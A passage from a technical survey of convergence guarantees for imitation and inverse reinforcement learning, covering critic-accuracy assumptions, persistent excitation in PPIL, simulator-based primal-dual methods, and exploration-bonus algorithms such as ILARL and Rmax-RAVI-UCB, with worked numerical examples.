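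$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\lambda+\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_k .$$

The constants contain $\ln A/(1-\gamma)$ and the square of the allowed distance from the initial weights. The second term is the bias from a reward regulariser of weight $\lambda$. The residual error $\varepsilon_k$ combines sampling noise, the critic's error and a linearisation error, and more rounds don't remove it.

The linearisation error arises because the proof treats a wide network as nearly linear in its weights. In round $k$ it is of order $k\,m^{-1/4}$ for networks of width $m$, so its average over the rounds is of order $T\,m^{-1/4}$. Keeping this average below $1/\sqrt T$ requires a width of order $T^6$. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds would need networks with a trillion hidden units, and the number of critic training steps in every round would have to be at least proportional to the width. The theorem shows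 that global convergence is possible in principle with large networks, but it provides little information about networks of ordinary size.

### Assuming an accurate critic

Other proofs place the assumption on the critic directly. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most likely:

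$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$ with an entropy bonus. This looks like behaviour cloning, but the policies come from rewards, and computing them requires the transition law or access to the environment. The gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[\mu_E(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

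For a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the feature vector, so the gradient vanishes exactly when the feature expectations match. The objective is then concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues also prove that the problem is the dual of maximising the policy's entropy subject to matching feature expectations.

Their algorithm alternates between one policy update and one reward update. The policy update sets each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its current value, which includes future entropy bonuses. These updates converge quickly for a fixed reward, so the policy can stay near-optimal for the current reward if the reward changes in small steps. For nonlinear rewards, the algorithm needs order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps to reach an approximate stationary point. The 2022 conference version uses exact action values.

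The journal version by Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, allows estimated values if their error is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ on every state-action pair. After $K$ iterations, both the average squared gradient and the policy's average distance from $\pi_{\theta}$ are of order $K^{-1/2}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The bound on the value error takes the place of a coverage assumption. On the 31-crossing road, it requires accurate values at crossing 30 even while the learner almost never goes there.

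The authors also assume ergodic dynamics, which they use to show that the gradient changes smoothly with $\theta$. Their smoothness constant grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. In the discounted problem, the flow equation gives a bound without that growth and without ergodicity. If $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ has length at most $L_r$ and changes at a rate of at most $L_g$, then changing $\theta$ by a distance $x$ changes any action value by at most $L_rx/(1-\gamma)$, and the occupancy measure by at most $L_rx/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. The gradient therefore changes by at most

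$$\left(\frac{L_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{2L_g}{1-\gamma}\right)x .$$

Removing the uniform bound on the critic is much harder if the learner has to estimate action values from its own trajectories.

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) first fit a model of the transitions to recorded data, then run the same kind of algorithm inside it. They assume that the fitted model is ergodic and that the critic is uniformly accurate within it. The second assumption is milder here because the learner can query its own model at any state, so the critic's accuracy depends on computation. Data is instead needed to fit the model. Every state-action pair that the expert visits must appear often enough in the recorded transitions, but pairs the expert never visits need not appear.

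Wu and colleagues make three such assumptions in their average-reward method. The first is that every policy's chain is ergodic. The second is a strong coverage assumption, that each chain's long-run distribution gives every state at least a fixed positive probability. In a town with 1,000 crossings, this minimum can't exceed 0.001, and a policy that avoids even one crossing violates the assumption. The third is that the critic's average error is small in the states that the optimal policy visits, where the learner may have little data. Under these assumptions, for a fixed reward, the policy's error falls to the level of the critic's error plus $\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon$ steps if the regularised problem is strongly convex, and in order $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps if it is only convex.

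### The linear-quadratic case

For one family of control problems, simple conditions can replace both assumptions. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, study a system whose state is a vector $x_t$, such as a drone's position and velocity. The action $u_t=-Kx_t$ moves it to $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The learner doesn't know the cost matrices $Q$ and $R$, and there is no discounting. The total cost is linear in the matrices

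$$\Sigma_K=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty x_tx_t^\top\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad K\Sigma_KK^\top,$$

which therefore play the role of the occupancy measure.

Stability takes the place of mixing. If the state is a single number that a policy multiplies by $c$ at each step, $\Sigma_K$ is proportional to $1/(1-c^2)$, which is about 5 for $c=0.9$, 50 for $c=0.99$ and 500 for $c=0.999$. Near $c=1$, a tiny change in the policy therefore causes a large change in the total cost. Cai and colleagues prove that suitable step sizes keep the learner away from the stability boundary. The cost player has to update slowly enough for the policy player to keep the total cost bounded.

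With exact gradients and a strongly convex regulariser, alternating steps converge from any stable policy to the unique solution of the regularised game. The squared gradient falls below $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon$ iterations. Under a further regularity condition, the distance to the solution eventually shrinks by a constant factor at every iteration. The solution need not match the expert exactly. If the learned costs lie inside the allowed set, the remaining difference between the learner's and the expert's $\Sigma_K$ equals the regulariser's gradient with respect to $Q$.

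Coverage comes from assuming that the matrix $\mathbb E[x_0x_0^\top]$ has full rank, so the starting states vary in every direction. This matrix is the first term of $\Sigma_K$, so every policy's data include all directions of the state space from the first step. In linear MDPs the starting states don't guarantee this, and the corresponding assumption, persistent excitation, has to hold for every policy the learner produces.

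## What is persistent excitation, and why was it needed?

The exponential policy update needs a value for every action in every state, and a large problem has too many states to store each value separately. Theorists therefore often study linear MDPs, in which a short list of parameters determines all the action values of a policy. A learner can estimate these parameters by least squares if the data it collects are varied enough, and persistent excitation is the assumption that they always are.

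### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features determines both the reward and the transitions:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,M_i(s').$$

The learner doesn't know the weights $w_i$ or the functions $M_i$. In the version that Viano et al. (2022) use, the features of each state-action pair are nonnegative and sum to one, and each $M_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ therefore amounts to drawing $i$ with probability $\phi_i(s,a)$ and then drawing the next state from $M_i$.

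Suppose a city has 5,000 bus stops and 12 lines. A passenger can board any line at any stop, and gets off at a random stop on that line. The state is the stop, the action is the line, and feature $i$ is 1 for line $i$ and 0 for the others. By the Bellman equations, the action values of any policy $\pi$ are linear in the features:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_i,\qquad \theta_i=w_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}M_i(s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

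Here $\theta_i$ is the reward for riding line $i$ plus the discounted average value of its stops. Twelve numbers replace 60,000 action values. The state occupancy simplifies in the same way, because the flow equation becomes

$$\nu_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^d\bar\phi_{\pi,i}\,M_i(s),$$

so it depends on the policy only through the $d$ feature expectations $\bar\phi_\pi$.

Bounds can therefore depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. The learner needs only the $d$ averages $\sum_{s'}M_i(s')V(s')$ for the value function $V$ it is using. It doesn't have to estimate the distributions $M_i$ themselves, which would involve 60,000 probabilities here and infinitely many parameters in a continuous state space.

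The saving depends on having a few features that determine the transitions. If the passenger's destination also depended on the boarding stop, 12 features would generally not be enough. Every finite MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, but then $d=SA$ and there is no saving.

### Varied data

To estimate the $d$ averages, the learner runs its policy, records transitions from $(s,a)$ to $s'$, and fits a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$ to $V(s')$. If it never boards line 7, its data contain no information about $\theta_7$. The gap can be harder to see when features overlap. If two features always rise and fall together in the data, the learner can estimate only their combined effect.

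Persistent excitation rules out such gaps for every policy $\pi_k$ that the algorithm produces. It requires a number $\beta>0$ such that

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_k}(s,a)\,\big(x\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)^2\;\ge\;\beta\qquad\text{for every vector }x\text{ of length }1.$$

Equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix $\sum\mu_{\pi_k}\phi\phi^\top$ is at least $\beta$. In the bus example, this matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the discounted shares of rides on each line. For a given policy, $\beta$ can therefore be at most the discounted share of rides on the least-used line.

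Persistent excitation comes from system identification, the part of control theory that estimates a system's equations from its inputs and outputs. Viano and colleagues cite a 1987 article by Narendra and Annaswamy on adaptive systems. A simple example is a machine whose output is $y_t=a\,u_t+b\,u_{t-1}$, where $u_t$ is the input and $a$ and $b$ are unknown. If an engineer holds the input at 1, every measurement equals $a+b$, so the engineer cannot determine $a$ and $b$ separately, however much data they collect. The covariance matrix of $(u_t,u_{t-1})$ has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction $(1,-1)$. If the engineer instead sets each input to $1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip, both eigenvalues are 1 and least squares recovers both coefficients.

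The engineer can choose an input that excites the system. An imitation learner collects data with policies chosen to resemble the expert, so there is less reason to expect the data to be varied.

### Proximal Point Imitation Learning

Viano and colleagues assumed persistent excitation to analyse Proximal Point Imitation Learning (PPIL). The method starts from the convex program of finding the occupancy measure in the polytope that minimises the learner's shortfall under the worst reward. When the reward weights are nonnegative and sum to one, this is the linear program of Syed and colleagues.

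Solving it directly has a practical drawback. Each flow equation has a multiplier, a price for violating it, and these multipliers act as state values $V(s)$. To turn state values into a choice of action, the learner has to know where each action leads. PPIL avoids this by splitting the constraint. It introduces a second variable $f$, a copy of the feature expectations, and requires

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_i f_i\,M_i(s),\qquad f=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

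The solutions are unchanged, but the second equation has its own multipliers $\theta_i$, and $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ acts as an action value. The learner can use this value to compare actions without a transition model.

PPIL solves the program in rounds. Each round minimises the worst-case shortfall plus a penalty for moving away from the previous round's solution:

$$\min_{\mu,f}\;\max_w\;\Big[w\cdot(\hat\phi_E-f)+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_{k-1})+\frac1\alpha\sum_s\nu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

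Here $\hat\phi_E$ is the estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. This is a proximal-point update. It differs from the alternating updates in GAIL and OAL because the reward responds to the new policy instead of the old one.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the expert takes the river road on half its trips and the learner on 45%. The reward weight $w$ for that road can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, and the step size is 0.1. An alternating method sets $w=1$, because the expert uses the road more, and moves the learner's share to 55%. In the next round it sets $w=-1$ and moves the share back to 45%, and this cycle repeats forever. With a squared distance as the penalty, the proximal update chooses the learner's new share $x$ to minimise $|0.5-x|+(x-0.45)^2/0.2$, and the minimum is at exactly $x=0.5$. The corresponding reward weight is $0.5$,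 which is just enough to move the learner from 45% to 50%.

The proximal update looks harder to compute, since the reward and the new policy depend on each other. For fixed $w$ and $\theta$, however, the minimisation over $\mu$ and $f$ has an explicit solution. Written for rewards instead of costs, what remains is to maximise

$$\mathcal G_k(w,\theta)=w\cdot\hat\phi_E-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V_\theta(s)-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_{i=1}^d f_{k-1,i}\,e^{\eta\,\delta_i},$$

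where

$$V_\theta(s)=\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_a\pi_{k-1}(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\,\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta},\qquad \delta_i=w_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}M_i(s')V_\theta(s')-\theta_i.$$

The function $V_\theta$ is a smoothed maximum of the action values, and $\delta_i$ is the amount by which $\theta_i$ violates the Bellman equation. If there are no violations, the last term is zero, and the objective is the expert's average reward minus the rescaled value the learner could reach by improving its policy, with a penalty for large changes. Maximising over $w$ finds a reward under which the expert still has an advantage.

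The objective is concave in $w$ and $\theta$ together, so the learner can improve the reward and the action values in the same gradient step, with no inner game between them. Each round then has three steps:

1. Run $\pi_{k-1}$ and collect transitions from its occupancy measure.
2. Take $T$ gradient steps on $\mathcal G_k$, using least squares to estimate the terms that involve the unknown $M_i$.
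3. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\alpha\,\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta}$ and rescale.

After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of its policies. With exact maximisation, its error falls as $1/K$, compared with $1/\sqrt K$ for OAL.

### Where β enters the guarantee

Persistent excitation implies that every feature expectation is at least $\beta$. Setting $x$ to 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere shows that the expectation of $\phi_i^2$ is at least $\beta$. Since $\phi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the expectation of $\phi_i$ is at least $\beta$ too. The $d$ feature expectations sum to one, so $\beta$ can't exceed $1/d$.

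This lower bound limits how large the critic's parameters can be. At the maximum of $\mathcal G_k$, the KL penalty changes the reward for feature $i$ by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old feature expectations. If no feature expectation is below $\beta$, that logarithm is at most $\ln(1/\beta)$. With $\eta=1$, the learner can therefore restrict its search to

$$|\theta_i|\le D=\frac{1+\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

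For the 12 bus lines, with $\gamma=0.99$ and the best possible $\beta=1/12$, the limit is about 350, only about 3.5 times the maximum true action value of 100.

Optimisation errors are more expensive. If the learner stops short of the maximum of $\mathcal G_k$ by $e_k$, the vector $f$ that it computes no longer equals the feature expectations of its new policy. The proof has to compare both vectors with those of the best policy, which involves dividing by the learner's feature expectations. A small mismatch can therefore grow by a factor of $1/\beta$. The theorem bounds the rescaled value gap, up to the error from the demonstrations, by

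$$\frac1K\Big(\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{\ln A}{\alpha}+\sum_k\big(C\sqrt{e_k}+e_k\big)\Big),\qquad C=\frac{1}{\beta\eta}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}}+\sqrt{8\eta}\Big)+\sqrt{\tfrac{18\alpha}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The term is $\ln d$ when the first policy's feature expectations are all equal, but otherwise it can be as large as $\ln(1/\beta)$. In the bus example with $\eta=\alpha=1$, $C$ is about 246. To keep the term with $C$ below 0.1, which corresponds to a value gap of 10, the learner has to come within about $2\times10^{-7}$ of the maximum in a typical round.

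The least-squares estimates also become less accurate as $\beta$ falls, because directions that appear rarely in the data have few effective observations. PPIL uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With $N$ independent transitions, the error in the $d$ averages is of order $D\sqrt{d/(\beta N)}$ once $N$ is large. The gradient also contains weights that can be as large as $1/\beta$. After $T$ gradient steps, the optimisation error $e_k$ in the theorem is of order $dD/(\beta\sqrt T)$.

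### The resulting sample counts

Together, these bounds give the guarantee. Let $\bar\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ be the rescaled target. The learner needs about $1/\bar\varepsilon$ rounds. The error $e_k$ falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so its square root falls like $T^{-1/4}$, and each round needs $T$ of order $\bar\varepsilon^{-4}$. Multiplying the two gives $\bar\varepsilon^{-5}$, the number of transitions that Viano and colleagues report. They also require $\bar\varepsilon^{-2}$ expert trajectories.

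Keeping track of the other factors gives $T$ of order $C^4(dD/\beta)^2/\bar\varepsilon^{4}$. Since $C$ contains $1/\beta$, it contributes four powers of $1/\beta$, and the gradient steps contribute the other two. Multiplying by the number of rounds and returning to the unscaled value gap yields

$$\frac{d^2}{\beta^6(1-\gamma)^9\,\varepsilon^5},$$

up to logarithms. This is how Viano and colleagues restate the interaction complexity in their 2024 follow-up. The formula may be too favourable. It allows about $T$ transitions per round, while the 2022 theorem asks for a batch larger by a factor of order $dD/\beta$. Each transition must also be an independent draw from the occupancy measure, which takes a whole run.

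The amount of expert data needed is far smaller. For $d=40$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=10$ and a 5% chance of failure, the 2022 theorem shows that about 1,480 trajectories of 231 steps are enough if the reward weights are nonnegative and sum to one. If the weights can be any unit vector, the errors in the 40 feature expectations can add up, and the follow-up's count of $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ gives 4,000 trajectories. For the same problem, the interaction formula gives at least $7\times10^{25}$, even with the largest possible $\beta$.

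### How strong the assumption is

Suppose each state-action pair has its own indicator feature. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, with the occupancy measure on the diagonal, so $\beta$ is the smallest occupancy of any pair. If every state has at least two actions, a deterministic policy never takes some of them, so $\beta$ is zero and the assumption fails. The 2024 paper calls persistent excitation very restrictive for this reason.

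PPIL's exponential rule gives every action a positive probability, so its policies are never exactly deterministic. But an action's probability can soon become negligible. If one of two actions is worth 1 less than the other in every round, then with $\alpha=1$ its probability after 20 rounds is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and $\beta$ can't be larger than that.

The assumption also conflicts with the aim of imitation. With 10 crossings and four directions at each, there are 40 pairs, and a deterministic expert never uses 30 of them. Persistent excitation forces the learner to give each of those 30 a weight of at least $\beta$, so the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures is at least $30\beta$. Reducing this distance to 0.01 requires policies with $\beta\le1/3000$. More generally, $\beta$ must shrink in proportion to the accuracy required under the worst reward, which raises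 the count from order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-11}$.

When exploration is hard, $\beta$ can be tiny from the start. PPIL begins with the uniform policy. On the road with 31 crossings, where one wrong action sends the car back to the start, this policy's occupancy for each action at the last crossing is about $3\times10^{-10}$.

| Policy, with indicator features | Largest possible $\beta$ | Factor $\beta^{-6}$ |
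|---|---|---|
| Visits 40 pairs equally often | $1/40$ | $4\times10^9$ |
| Within 0.01 of a deterministic expert (10 states, 4 actions) | $1/3000$ | $7\times10^{20}$ |
| Uniform on the 31-crossing road | $3\times10^{-10}$ | more than $10^{56}$ |

The assumption is weaker when there are fewer features. The bus passenger has to ride all 12 lines but doesn't have to ride each of them from every stop, and $\beta^{-6}$ can be as low as 3 million. But a commuter who uses only two lines still violates the assumption.

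In 2022, Viano and colleagues defended persistent excitation as a common assumption in reinforcement-learning theory, citing six earlier works that use it. They could reasonably call their result an advance, because earlier guarantees for imitation either covered only fixed-length episodes, small tabular problems or linear-quadratic control, or required a simulator or a finite concentrability coefficient. PPIL's guarantee covers discounted problems with arbitrarily many states, and its learner only needs to run policies and restart them.

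Their claim that the assumption is much weaker than earlier ones is harder to accept, because in the linear MDP they study, persistent excitation itself implies a form of coverage. By the flow equation, the expert's and the learner's state occupancies are both weighted sums of $\nu_0$ and the same distributions $M_i$. The expert's weight on each $M_i$ is at most $1/\beta$ times the learner's, so the expert can't visit any state more than $1/\beta$ times as often as the learner. The assumption is weaker than full concentrability only in that the learner may avoid some of the expert's actions in particular states.

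Viano and colleagues also point out that their error-propagation theorem extends beyond problems with a few features, since indicator features make any finite MDP linear. With these features, the theorem no longer restricts the transitions, but its constant $C$ still depends on $\beta$, which is now the smallest occupancy of any state-action pair.

### A simulator instead of excitation

*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) assumes that the learner has a generative model it can query at any state, so the learner doesn't depend on its own policies for data. The paper doesn't require ergodicity or a linear transition law.

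Their algorithm works with the original linear program, without the copied variable. It looks for the occupancy measure among mixtures of a fixed set of distributions over state-action pairs, and for the state values among combinations of a fixed set of functions. It then takes small gradient steps on the mixture weights, the value coefficients and the reward weights. After $N$ iterations with $m$ demonstrations, the rescaled value gap is at most of order

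$$\ln(1/\delta)\left(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac1{\sqrt m}\right)$$

plus an approximation error, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a given accuracy, the number of iterations therefore grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, far more slowly than PPIL's interaction count.

Even a small approximation error can add a lot to the bound on the value gap. If the best mixture differs from the target occupancy measure by a total of 0.001 in absolute value, this alone adds 20 to the bound when $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards are in $[0,1]$. Viano and colleagues also object that there is good intuition for choosing features that represent values, but not for choosing features that represent occupancies. PPIL needs only features that represent values.

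A mixture of fixed distributions may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. With a limited set of value functions, the algorithm checks only weighted sums of the flow equations. For example, if two crossings have identical value features, the algorithm can't detect that a candidate has too much traffic at one and too little, by the same amount, at the other. The policy it extracts would then have a different occupancy measure from the one it optimised, and possibly a much lower return.

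Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore introduce a coherence assumption on the value features. Let $v_\theta(s)$ be the amount by which the mixture with weights $\theta$ violates the flow equation at $s$. For every $\theta$ and every function $u$ with values between $-2$ and $2$, some permitted combination $\tilde u$ of the features must satisfy

$$\sum_s v_\theta(s)\,u(s)=\sum_s v_\theta(s)\,\tilde u(s).$$

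Any violation that appears in a weighted sum of the flow equations then also appears in one the algorithm checks. The features need to represent only one value function well, that of the best policy for the reward the program selects. Kamoutsi and colleagues give a second guarantee that doesn't assume coherence, but it requires features that can also represent the values of the imperfect policy the algorithm returns, and nobody knows that policy in advance.

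Coherence holds if the rows of the feature matrix are orthonormal. The matrix has one row per state, so orthonormal rows require at least as many features as states, which defeats the purpose of using features. Coherence is possible with fewer features, but the learner can't easily check it because the violations $v_\theta$ depend on the unknown transition law. Persistent excitation is easier to check, because the learner can compute the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance in each batch of its own data. When that eigenvalue approaches zero, the learner has to seek out the missing feature directions, for example with an exploration bonus.

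## How were the exploration assumptions removed?

Persistent excitation assumes that the learner's data are varied, but a learner can also vary its data itself by exploring where its estimates are poor. The algorithms ILARL (Viano et al., 2024) and Rmax-RAVI-UCB (Moulin et al., 2025) do this in discounted linear MDPs. Their guarantees do not assume ergodicity, coverage or persistent excitation.

### Deliberate exploration under changing rewards

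Both algorithms build on the regret decomposition, in which a policy player competes with the expert while a reward player keeps changing the reward. Each new reward depends on the policies so far, which makes the changes hard to predict. The proofs therefore treat the rewards as if an adversary had chosen them, so the policy player's regret must stay small against any sequence of rewards.

Imitation is easier than most problems with adversarial rewards, because the learner computes each reward function itself and knows its value at every state-action pair. Only the transition law is unknown. To learn about it, the policy player adds an exploration bonus to its value estimates:

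$$b(s,a)=c\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs. The bonus is large if $\phi(s,a)$ points in a direction that is rare in the data. For the city with 12 bus lines, it is $c/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a line that the learner has ridden $n$ times. Both papers set $c$ to roughly $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,200 for 12 lines and $\gamma=0.99$ if we ignore constants and logarithms. Until the learner has ridden a line about 144 times, the bonus alone exceeds 100, the largest possible value.

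To see how bonuses replace coverage, let $Q_k$ be the estimated action values in round $k$, $V_k$ their average under the current policy $\pi_k$, and

$$\delta_k(s,a)=r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_k(s')-Q_{k+1}(s,a)$$

the error in the next update. The flow equation then gives

$$\langle\mu_E-\mu_k,r_k\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\nu_E(s)\big[\pi_E(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big]Q_k(s,a)+\langle\mu_E-\mu_k,\delta_k\rangle+\langle\mu_E-\mu_k,\,Q_{k+1}-Q_k\rangle.$$

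The exponential policy update controls the first term. The second term includes the error on the expert's state-action pairs, where the learner may have little data. Earlier proofs needed coverage or an accurate critic to bound this error. With high probability, a large enough bonus prevents the update from underestimating, so $-2b\le\delta_k\le0$. The expert's part, $\langle\mu_E,\delta_k\rangle$, is then at most zero and can be dropped from the upper bound. The remaining part is at most $2\langle\mu_k,b\rangle$, twice the average bonus on the learner's own pairs. If that average is large, the learner is visiting pairs it has little data on, and the new data will reduce the bonus.

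On the road with 31 crossings, a learner that chooses at random reaches the last crossing with a probability of about one in a billion. Suppose instead that a learner knows the first ten crossings, has found no reward there, and has never tried the correct action at crossing 10. It values this action at 100. Moving on from crossing 9 is therefore worth 99, while the wrong action there, which leads back to the start, is worth about 89.5. The learner comes to prefer the correct action at every crossing it knows, so it heads for the unexplored part of the road. After some visits, the unexplored part begins at crossing 11 instead, and the time to reach the end of the road no longer doubles with each additional crossing.

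### ILARL step by step

The name ILARL stands for imitation learning via adversarial reinforcement learning. The learner starts from the uniform policy and an estimate $\hat\phi_E$ of the expert's feature expectations. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for $\tau$ episodes, stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, and keep the last transition of each episode.
2. Compute the matrix $\Lambda$, the bonus $b$ and the policy's feature expectations $\hat\phi_\pi$ from this batch.
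3. Update the reward and the values $\tau$ times, using the same batch. The reward weights move by a small multiple of $\hat\phi_E-\hat\phi_\pi$, and the learner shrinks them back to length 1 if they become too long. A least-squares fit of $V(s')$ to $\phi(s,a)$ predicts the value of the next state. The new action value is the reward, plus $\gamma$ times this prediction, plus the bonus, clipped to lie between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.
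4. Average the $\tau$ action-value functions into $\bar Q$, multiply each action's probability by $e^{\eta\bar Q(s,a)}$, and rescale.

After $K$ transitions in total, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

ILARL discards each batch after a single policy update, even though the recorded transitions remain correct when the reward or the policy changes. It does this because the proof that the bonus is large enough relies on fresh data. Standard inequalities bound the least-squares error for a value function fixed in advance, but the learner's value functions depend on the data, so the bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. $V_k$ averages $Q_k$ under the current policy, so with old data the proof would have to cover every policy the algorithm could have reached. Viano and colleagues report that the known ways of counting such policies either reintroduce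 a dependence on the number of states and actions or make the regret grow linearly. If the learner fixes its policy before collecting the batch, only $Q_k$ can vary, and $Q_k$ has about $d^2$ parameters.

The batches explain the rate. With constants and logarithms omitted, the rescaled value gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{K}}+c\,\sqrt{\frac d\tau}$$

plus the error from the demonstrations. The first part is the regret of the exponential rule after only $K/\tau$ updates, and the second is the average bonus after $\tau$ observations. Larger batches give better values but fewer updates. The best compromise has $\tau$ proportional to $\sqrt K$, and both parts then shrink like $K^{-1/4}$. Halving the value gap therefore takes 16 times as many transitions. Substituting $c=d/(1-\gamma)$ and returning to the unscaled value gap gives

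$$K=\frac{d^3}{(1-\gamma)^8\,\varepsilon^4},$$

up to a factor of $\ln A$ and other logarithms.

Viano and colleagues state this as a number of state-action pairs in their theorem and as a number of trajectories in their comparison with other methods. The two numbers are the same because ILARL keeps one pair from each episode. The number of environment steps is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on average. The theorem also requires about $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ expert trajectories, the same as PPIL, and holds for any expert policy.

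### Values without a last step

In a problem with $H$ steps, the learner can compute all its values in one backward pass. The values at step $H$ are just rewards, because nothing happens afterward. They determine the values at step $H-1$, and so on back to the start. A discounted problem has no last step, so the learner has no place to start such a pass.

Each ILARL update instead uses the state values from the previous update, although the reward has changed since then. This creates the third term in the identity above, $\langle\mu_E-\mu_k,Q_{k+1}-Q_k\rangle$. The expert's half is harmless. Because $\mu_E$ is the same in every round, the changes in $Q$ cancel when we add them up, except for the first and the last. The learner's half doesn't cancel completely, since $\mu_k$ changes too. Apart from the first and last terms, it adds up to

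$$\sum_{k=2}^K\langle\mu_k-\mu_{k-1},\,Q_k\rangle\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{k=2}^K\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_k(s,a)-\mu_{k-1}(s,a)\big|.$$

The error is small if the learner's occupancy measure changes slowly. ILARL changes its policy only once per batch, and the exponential rule keeps each change small. For instance, with $\eta=0.0001$ and action values between 0 and 100, one update can raise the probability of an action by no more than about 1%.

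For problems with fixed-length episodes, the same paper gives a faster algorithm called BRIG (best response imitation learning). In each round, the reward player moves first, and the policy player responds to a reward it already knows. The policy player runs LSVI-UCB, a standard method for linear MDPs that computes optimistic values by a backward pass and picks the action with the highest value in each state. The order of moves is essential because a greedy learner that responded to the previous reward could alternate forever between the river road and the hill road, and its regret would grow linearly.

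Greedy choices also let the learner use the transitions from all earlier episodes, because the value of a state is now the largest of its action values and so has only as many parameters as $Q$. BRIG needs about $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. ILARL's method applied to the same problem would need $H^6d^3/\varepsilon^4$ episodes.

Viano and colleagues couldn't extend this improvement to the discounted setting. A tiny change in the values can make a greedy policy switch from one road to the other. The two occupancy measures may then have no states in common after the start, which makes the sum of their absolute differences close to 2. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound above allows an error of nearly 200 for each such switch, while the rescaled value gap can't exceed 1.

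### Rmax-RAVI-UCB and the artificial heaven

Viano and colleagues suggested that a better policy player for discounted problems would improve their result, and Moulin and colleagues found one. It updates its policy after every episode, learns from all the transitions recorded so far, and still uses the exponential rule to keep the changes small.

Clipping is one obstacle to reusing data. An exponential policy depends on the sum of all earlier $Q$ functions. If each of them is linear in the features, so is the sum, and a single vector can store it. Clipping breaks this linearity, so the learner would have to store every earlier parameter vector and bonus, and the proof would have to account for all the policies they could produce.

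But without clipping, the bonuses can make the values grow without limit, because larger values need larger bonuses. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and a poorly explored action needs a bonus equal to 5% of the largest current value. Each update can then multiply the largest value by $0.99+0.05=1.04$, so after 100 updates it can be about 50 times as large.

The solution adapts Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. The learner imagines an additional state, which Moulin and colleagues call heaven, where every step earns the largest possible reward for ever. In the imagined MDP, each action leads to heaven with a probability $p(s,a)$ that depends on its bonus. With the settings used in the theorem for $K$ episodes,

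$$\frac{p(s,a)}{1-p(s,a)}=K^{\,2b(s,a)-1}.$$

For a million episodes, $p$ is one in a million when the bonus is 0, about 0.001 when it is 0.25, one half when it is 0.5, and 0.999 when it is 0.75. With $\hat P$ for the estimated transition law and a largest reward of 1, the update is

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\big(1-p(s,a)\big)\Big[r_k(s,a)+b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)V_k(s')\Big]+\frac{p(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

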